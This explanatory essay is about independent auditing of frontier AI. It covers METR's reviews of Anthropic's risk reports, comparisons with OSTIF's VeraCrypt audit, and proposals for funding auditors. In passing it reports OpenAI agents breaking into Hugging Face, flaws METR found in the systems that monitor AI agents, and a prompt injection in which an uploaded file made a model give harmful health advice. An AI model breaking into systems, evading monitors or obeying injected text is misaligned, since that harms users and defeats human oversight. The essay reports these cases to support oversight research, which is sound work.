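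Most of Anthropic's automatic tests could no longer support this argument because its models already scored near the maximum. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey METR had criticised in March. It had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic's report, none of them believed the model met the threshold.

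Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a different answer. Three thought it was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but pointed out that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

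One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR had written in March that all five changed their answers, and found the error only when it returned to the same survey two months later. The mistake is much like the one Quarkslab found in VeraCrypt's self-test, which reported that every cipher had passed even though two of them had no tests.

The other problems were more serious than one miscounted answer:

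- The lowest estimate that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had picked it, the real figure could have been 1% or 49%, and 49% would not support calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.
- The wording may have nudged people. The survey opened by telling them that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question sat in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".
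- Employees may simply be bad judges. METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they had left it sceptical that people can estimate such effects on their own work.
- The question was too narrow. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had addressed only full automation.

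Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, so that it could serve as an early warning for the rest. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It said that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, as did the absence of any report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. This outside evidence is also why METR rated no issue critical. Without it, METR wrote, it would have asked for much more information and called some of the issues critical if the answers were inadequate. The severity ratings alone therefore make Anthropic's argument look stronger than METR judged it to be.

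METR again produced two versions of its review and recommended the original. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would revise its report to make clear that one employee had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" where it mentioned software improvements. On that basis, METR withdrew one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant and three minor issues. Most of these called for a better survey or a new argument. The review ran from 6 March to 8 May. Anthropic again held a veto but made no redactions.

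### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

In all of these reviews, METR was responding to a document that Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is instead its own assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and supervised AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

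METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. This arrangement seems a clear improvement on a veto, since a company can protect its secrets without controlling what METR concludes from them.

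The companies still had a good deal of influence. Any of them could withdraw unannounced until it approved its non-public facts for release, so the public cannot tell whether another company joined and then dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

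METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the process and decisions along the way, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. An editor might make similar cuts for ordinary reasons, but readers cannot judge whether METR made the right ones.

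### The August 2026 report and the pace of research

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report was 186 pages long, and in it Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. METR reviewed two of the report's sections under very different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

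Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the older arrangement and expected different terms for future work.

The section on automated research got much closer attention because METR was already inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

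From the private version of the August report, METR also found that the public version had understated how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that the acceleration was considerable, but put it at less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

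The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers of the public report could not have noticed these omissions. In the two sabotage reviews, METR had also compared a public text with a private one and found that the differences did little harm.

METR published its much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's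 models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. A task is well-specified if someone can state clearly what the model should do and grade the result.

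The main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, consistent with its criticism of the earlier survey.

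Other evidence had convinced METR more than the benchmark analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much Anthropic had gained from better methods rather than more computing power), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR was allowed to tell readers when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

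Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but must trust METR on what it implies. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

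Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having a report at all. He also inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. That inference may go too far, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted material would make the estimate more or less certain.

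The scope also changed during the review. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. Quarkslab and VeraCrypt's developer had also agreed to leave a diagnostic tool out of their audit, but few people used that tool. METR disclosed the change in scope, and also that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

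As with VeraCrypt, the headline was simpler than the finding. The one-line summary of an AP (2026) story was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omitted the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further than METR's formal review. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

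### Incidents and tests of monitoring

In September 2026 METR and Anthropic agreed that METR would investigate incidents involving Anthropic's AI agents. METR does not appear to have reported yet. Its list of publications, *Updates*, included no such report in late November, and neither did its home page on 5 December. The home page did feature a finished investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such investigations examine past events, so they can show that a safety claim was wrong but do not test it in advance.

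METR also gave OpenAI recommendations on its risk experiments for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It summarised those recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, five days before the pilot review.

METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to supervise AI agents inside their companies. It published the results for Anthropic in March 2026 and for OpenAI in October, each after three weeks of testing. These tests resemble the VeraCrypt audit more than METR's other work does, because they examined software with specific flaws that a developer can fix. OpenAI reported that it had patched the flaws affecting its live systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR had not verified this. By contrast, anyone can download VeraCrypt 1.19 and check its fixes.

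### The reviews beside the VeraCrypt audit

The table compares METR's main reviews and assessments with the VeraCrypt audit on the five features that seemed worth copying. METR's own two assessments have no entry for fixes because there was no developer's text to correct.

| Audit | Who arranged it | What was fixed in place | What the auditor saw | What the public got | Fixes at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
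| VeraCrypt, October 2016 | OSTIF chose the auditor and paid | Version 1.18, with digital fingerprints | All source code in scope | Full report, apart from a few problems reported privately | Version 1.19, the same day |
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic brought in METR | The report's last draft, of 26 October | Unredacted report, internal papers, written answers, one staff interview | Full review; Anthropic checked it and changed nothing | Revised report, the same day |
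| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic brought in METR | Two dated drafts of the report | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Both reviews, with one issue reworded; Anthropic held a veto | Revised draft, with the public version still to follow |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | Anthropic brought in METR | The report as of 27 April | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, other internal evidence | Both reviews, without redactions; Anthropic held a veto | Two changes of wording expected |
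| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR ran it; four companies volunteered | A four-week period | Best internal models, unedited chains of thought, internal information | METR's own text, with non-public facts the companies had approved | None to make |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | METR, by agreement with Anthropic and without payment | The pace of progress as of October | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Conclusions, without most of the best evidence | None to make |

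## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic brought in METR for every review of its risk reports but paid for none of them. OSTIF both chose and paid VeraCrypt's auditors. People who doubt an auditor's independence usually ask about the money first, and METR's experience suggests they should also ask who chose the auditor.

### Four powers over an auditor

Independence is easier to judge when split into four powers that somebody holds over every audit:

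- choosing the auditor
- paying for the work
- setting the scope
- controlling the auditor's future work, including access to the next model as well as the next contract.

The fewer of these powers a developer holds, the more independent its auditor is. Different parties can hold different powers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay for the review.

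Independence is different from competence. TrueCrypt's anonymous developers had no power over the auditors at iSEC, but the auditors still missed the worst flaw in the Windows driver. An AI company's own safety team can be highly competent without being independent.

Independence is different from good faith. An honest auditor can go easy on a client without noticing, so calling an auditor dependent doesn't imply dishonesty. Outsiders can also check who hired and paid an auditor much more easily than they can check the auditor's good faith.

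### How OSTIF divides the powers

OSTIF, a small team from Chicago, had an audit programme of $2.8 million in 2025, with ten funding bodies and eight audit firms, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It published 24 audits, and 49 projects received direct security review. Overhead took 13% of the money. Even if all the rest had gone to the 24 published audits, their average cost would have been only about $100,000.

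Donors fund the audits, while OSTIF works out the scope, selects the audit team and handles publication. Developers have some influence over the scope, as VeraCrypt's did, but they do not choose the auditor or decide whether OSTIF hires it again.

Donors often include companies that use the software, and some donors have closer ties to it. OSTIF lists Brink and Chaincode Labs, which both support Bitcoin developers, as the funders of Quarkslab's audit of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin program. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project for running software across many computers, funded an audit of some Kubernetes components. OSTIF's role as an intermediary between funder and auditor matters more when the funder is a foundation that hosts the project, because such a foundation has mixed motives, while a company that relies on a program has good reason to want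 its flaws found.

OSTIF also has many projects to offer, so an audit firm that annoys one developer can work on another's program next, and no single developer has much power over the firm's future. But the firm does have a reason to please OSTIF, which has its own interests even though it isn't the developer. A fund that depends on donations looks more useful when its audits find serious problems. OSTIF did describe VeraCrypt's flaws in harsher terms than the auditors did, though this is weak evidence of bias, especially as Quarkslab kept its own ratings in the report.

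### Do auditors please whoever pays them?

The argument for copying OSTIF goes roughly as follows:

1. An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays tends to please that company.
2. A fund that chooses and pays the auditor removes the reason to do so.
3. Other things being equal, then, people should put more trust in findings that a fund has commissioned.

The usual examples used to support the claim that auditors please their clients come from finance. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could try another.

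Such stories are easy to find after a disaster, but they are weak evidence of how ordinary auditors behave. A randomised trial is much better evidence, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit each year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure its pollution. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Regulators, auditors and plants still told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Some said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements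 cost to take.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
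- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit, and many of these readings were just below the limit. The new system cut the rate of such false readings by about 80%. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system reduced this by 50% to 70%. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an accurate report.

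Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the improvement. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired it, so truthful reporting must have depended on the arrangement as well as on the auditors' honesty.

The trial strongly supports the claim that auditors please the companies that choose and pay them, at least in a market as bad as this one. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending the financial tie between auditors and plants, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They did have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. They thought the changes needed one another, since random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work, and repeat measurements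 would be a weak deterrent while auditors still depended on plants to rehire them.

OSTIF has adopted only some of this package. It chooses the auditor and arranges payment, but it does not routinely send a second team to repeat part of the first team's work. Repeat checks would be even harder for an AI fund, because another team can check a pollution reading by measuring again ten days later, but nobody can measure whether the risk of catastrophe is low. The closest equivalent would be a second reviewer who repeats part of an audit without knowing what the first reviewer concluded.

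Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The effect would probably be smaller in AI, where nobody has shown that auditors sell reports without doing the work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that assessors rotate between companies, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says rotation can reduce the risk of capture. Gujarat's experience is still a reason to be wary of relying on minor safeguards, since its auditors misreported even though it had had a rotation rule for years.

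### METR, and the limits of outside money

METR is a good test of whether outside money removes the reason to please a developer. Its policy is to rely mainly on donations, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as the way to keep its evaluations trustworthy.

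Developers give METR large amounts of free access to their models, which it needs for its research. A developer could in principle end this free access, though METR could presumably buy some of what it needs.

METR does not seem to be limited by money. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about 25 times the size of OSTIF's audit programme for all of 2025. METR's costs are also higher because, as Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained, it has to compete for staff with the companies whose arguments it checks.

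Yet METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with developers had affected its work. Donations had removed its financial reason to please Anthropic, but METR still needed Anthropic's permission to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors who depend on future access may avoid findings or disclosures that would put it at risk. Independent researchers face harsher pressure because, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), people who probe models without an agreement risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

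METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, which covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can also evaluate closed models after release without the developer's help, but only with the access a customer has.

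A fund for AI audits would therefore remove the auditor's financial reason to please the developer, but the auditor would still depend on the developer for access. This dependence hardly exists in open-source software, because a developer cannot withdraw code that everyone already has. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than open-source projects. An auditor who loses access to Anthropic or OpenAI loses a large part of the field, whereas OSTIF can send its auditors to other projects.

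Independent funding may still have helped. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, and a firm that depended on Anthropic's fees would have had more to lose by doing so.

Donors may also bias an auditor. METR describes its mission in terms of avoiding catastrophe, so many of its supporters presumably already worry about AI and might lose interest after a run of reassuring reports. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. So far, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's reassuring conclusions, which is evidence against a strong bias of this kind.

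### Other ways of paying

In many arrangements, the developer being audited hires and pays the assessor directly. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic joined with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to set up an evaluation practice. They propose forbidding evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, to avoid the combination of auditing and consulting that compromised Arthur Andersen.

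Some organisations mix their sources of income. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. Mixed funding is less worrying than depending on one client, though the size of each contract matters more than the number of funders.

Governments can pay too. Brundage and colleagues put the British AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million a year in January 2026, with more than 100 technical staff. No developer appoints it or pays its salaries. But its tests of unreleased models have depended on developers granting access, so it has the same problem as METR. Government funding also brings other difficulties, such as changes in political priorities and limits on salaries.

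Assessors have started to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, the research institute RAND and AVERI, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes AVERI as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. METR staff co-wrote the forum's initial statement, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

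Kalkar and colleagues take as a model the AEF-1 rule that people should not evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. The rule is sensible, particularly because many qualified people have worked for AI developers and may still own stock. It protects against an individual's conflict of interest, but a team with no shares in Anthropic can still depend on Anthropic for access.

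### Pooling the money

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed the closest AI equivalent to OSTIF. Developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay assessors in place of the individual companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding. The fund would also set requirements for assessors' experience and security, approve evaluation methods, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

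Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company, because leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. The multiplication is right:

- 0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
- 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The contribution depends on capital spending related to general-purpose AI, but Koivula and Tlaie describe the range only as the companies' capital expenditures. For a large technology company, that could include warehouses, offices and servers unrelated to AI. If AI made up half the spending, the contributions would fall to about $5 million to $25 million. Capital spending is also an awkward measure for a developer that rents much of its computing power, since rent may not count towards it.

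Even at $5 million, a single company's contribution would be nearly twice the size of OSTIF's 2025 audit programme. But the companies would join voluntarily and could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals about content decisions, has a similar weakness. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

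Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory pool of money that companies would have to pay into in advance by law. An administrator would choose the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator, which is stricter than Koivula and Tlaie's plan to include industry's views. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines, and public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors. Part of the pool would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. This would restore something like Gujarat's repeat measurements.

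An industry-wide levy could raise money in much the same way, managed by either an industry body or an independent one. If developers ran the body collecting the levy, they would no longer choose an auditor individually but could still choose one as a group, and they might all prefer a lenient one.

Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural employers of auditors because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV, the inspection organisations that now check German cars.

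Boilers explode one at a time, though, and an insurer can learn from each explosion. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be global and affect many systems at once, and they think insurance would need strong liability laws to work. An insurer has little reason to study disasters so large that the insurer could never pay the claims, and risk reports mostly discuss disasters of this kind. Insurers might be better suited to commissioning audits of everyday failures.

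Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could also pay, much as OSTIF raises money from a program's users. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any of these models, because there was little evidence about how well they work.

The table shows who would hold each of the four powers.

| Arrangement | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Sets the scope | Controls future work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeraCrypt audit | OSTIF | Donors, through OSTIF | OSTIF and Quarkslab, with some input from the developer | OSTIF |
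| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator | Mainly the plant |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The regulator | The researchers and the regulator |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, through access |
| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Mainly the fund | The fund for contracts, developers for access |

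### Why developers want to choose

Developers have some legitimate reasons to choose their own assessors. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessments to be secure, "fit-for-purpose" and done "where appropriate". Those phrases leave much to the developer's judgement, but security is a real concern. Unlike VeraCrypt's auditors, an auditor of a closed model may learn training methods that competitors would pay a lot to know, or where the model's defences are weak.

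Assessors can also be targets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave METR access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably ask about an assessor's security before sharing anything secret.

Charnock and colleagues suggest contract terms that would reduce this risk, such as background checks, company-managed devices and rules on storing notes. They also warn that a developer with too much control over an assessor's access or notes could undermine the assessment. A company that manages the auditor's laptop can protect its secrets, but it might be able to see what the auditor is investigating.

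Skill is another reason. Brundage and colleagues estimated that there were probably only a few hundred full-time specialists in frontier AI safety evaluation, spread over a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A fund that assigned auditors at random from a longer list might pick people who could not follow the developer's argument. Their audit would be independent but incompetent, and could reassure the public without good reason.

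But a developer can check an auditor's security without making the final choice. It could clear several auditors in advance and let a fund assign one of them, much as the researchers in Gujarat drew on auditors the regulator had already certified. Someone other than the developer would have to review its refusals, because there are so few qualified auditors that it might need to reject only two or three on security grounds to get the one it wanted.

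## What is audited: source code, a model, or a claim

OSTIF's auditors examined two archives of source code. A fund for AI audits would first have to decide whether its auditors should read the software that runs a model, test the model, or check the developer's claims about risk. People call all three "AI audits", but they need different methods, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

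### Files, behaviour and arguments

Quarkslab's report printed a SHA-256 fingerprint for each of VeraCrypt's two archives. SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same number, but changing even one character changes the number completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Anyone with what appears to be the VeraCrypt 1.18 source code can compute its fingerprint in seconds and compare it with the one in the report. If they match, the copy is identical to what the auditors examined.

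If Quarkslab found a mistake on a certain line, everyone with a matching file has the same mistake on the same line. A match doesn't show that the code is safe, or that the ready-made program most people download was built from that code.

A trained model is also stored in files, so anyone who holds its weights can compute their fingerprint. The developer of a closed model could publish the fingerprint without releasing the weights. But auditors want to know what the model does, and a fingerprint only identifies the files. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, so auditors have to ask it many times and report how often each kind of answer occurs.

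The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, it would fail all of another ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is also wide, from about 0.3% to 45%. An auditor who finds a bad cipher in VeraCrypt's source code doesn't need to estimate a rate, because the cipher is there every time someone inspects that version of the code.

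A safety claim rests on more than tests of the model. When Anthropic wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, it drew on test results, facts about how it trains and supervises its models, and assumptions about how they could do harm. An auditor can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion, as METR came close to doing in its review of the section on automated research. Testing the model also would not have revealed that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in its staff survey.

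Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which people examine one component and treat the result as settling the risk from the whole company. They see risk as coming from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. An auditor can make the opposite mistake by checking only the reasoning in a risk report and trusting the measurements behind it. Valid reasoning from a bad measurement can still lead to the wrong conclusion.

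### An audit of 25 AI projects

OSTIF has already applied its methods to AI software. In late 2024, it worked with the security firm Ada Logics to audit 25 widely used open-source projects, with funding from Alpha-Omega. Korczynski and Korczynski, of Ada Logics, describe the results. The projects included tools for training models, programs for running them, such as Ollama and llama.cpp, and AI agents such as AutoGPT. The auditors examined the software around the models but not the models themselves.

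Korczynski and Korczynski spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in total. They acknowledge that this left much to discover, and present it as a demonstration of what the bare minimum of effort can achieve. They also collected data on how each project was run, so the work was partly a survey. By comparison, the VeraCrypt audit took 32 person-days, or about 250 hours at eight hours a day.

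The auditors chose projects by popularity, activity and relevance to AI development, without first consulting the maintainers, and reported flaws to the maintainers privately. The public report names the 25 projects but does not match findings to them or give version numbers, so users cannot tell whether a program had a serious flaw or whether Ada Logics reviewed the version they have. Withholding these details protected users of unrepaired software but made the report much less useful than Quarkslab's for checking a particular program.

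Most of the weaknesses would have been familiar to any security auditor:

- 16 projects had no security policy, which would tell outsiders how to report a flaw responsibly.
- 19 did not use automated tools to scan their code for security mistakes.
- 20 relied on other software with known vulnerabilities, and five of these had at least 100 vulnerable components each.
- None consistently had two maintainers approve each change before accepting it.

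Ada Logics also added fuzzing to one project. Fuzzing runs a program on many unusual inputs to see what breaks. It has since found nearly 50 bugs in that project, at least ten of them relevant to security.

The auditors found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI. Thirteen of the projects had disclosed vulnerabilities in the previous two years, but only one of those vulnerabilities belonged to a recognised AI category. Finding ten in 100 hours suggests that such flaws were common and that few people had been looking for them.

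Some of the ten had a cause that a programmer can find in the code. Several were prompt injections, in which a model treats text from an untrusted person as an instruction with more authority. The applications had combined trusted and untrusted text without properly separating them.

In two other cases, the applications downloaded data for a model to learn from or read, but failed to check that it was the data they expected. Comparing fingerprints is a standard way to do this. Korczynski and Korczynski report that none of the 25 projects used fingerprints, digital signatures or records of origin to check what they downloaded.

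One vulnerability had no obvious location in the code. It was in an application that lets people upload documents and images and ask a language model about them. The auditors showed that someone who controlled one of the files could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore information in the other files, but they "could not point to a particular line in the code" as the root cause. They found the problem by considering the application's purpose. People were supposed to use it with files from untrusted sources, and it had no protection against harmful ones.

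Every line of that application may have done what its programmer intended. The harm came from the model's response to what it read, so the same application might be more or less dangerous with a different model. A finding like this can still have a severity rating and a description of the harm, as Quarkslab's findings did. But checking later whether the problem is fixed would mean testing the application and model together, because there is no faulty line of code to inspect.

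The project is good evidence that OSTIF's way of auditing works for AI software, but much weaker evidence about auditing AI models. A firm could read every line of Ollama's code without learning whether a model run on it has dangerous abilities.

### When the weights are public

Open-weight models remove much of the secrecy that surrounds closed ones, so any difficulties that remain in auditing them must have other causes.

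CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model during them.

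Evaluators who lack a model's weights may be unable to run all their tests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cybersecurity tests. They based their estimate of its overall cybersecurity ability on a single 41-task benchmark, so that estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

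Public weights also let a second evaluator repeat the work. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers GLM-5.2, using the institute's own tests. Both institutes found that the model's cybersecurity skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, although it was closer to the older Opus 4.5 on the British institute's longer exercises. The second evaluation is somewhat like the repeat pollution measurements in Gujarat, and it did not require Z.ai's permission.

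Even so, CAISI had to make choices that Quarkslab did not face, such as which form of the model to test. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check for mistakes in its setup and for any significant loss of performance from compression. It could easily have improved the report by printing a fingerprint of the weights. Without one, readers could not use the report to tell the old files from the new if Z.ai ever replaced those on Hugging Face.

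CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommended and, for mathematics tests, a Z.ai prompt that told the model how to lay out its answers. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, even though adding a prompt doesn't change a model's fingerprint. Compressing the weights, by contrast, changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect the answers. A fingerprint is therefore a poor guide to whether two models behave alike.

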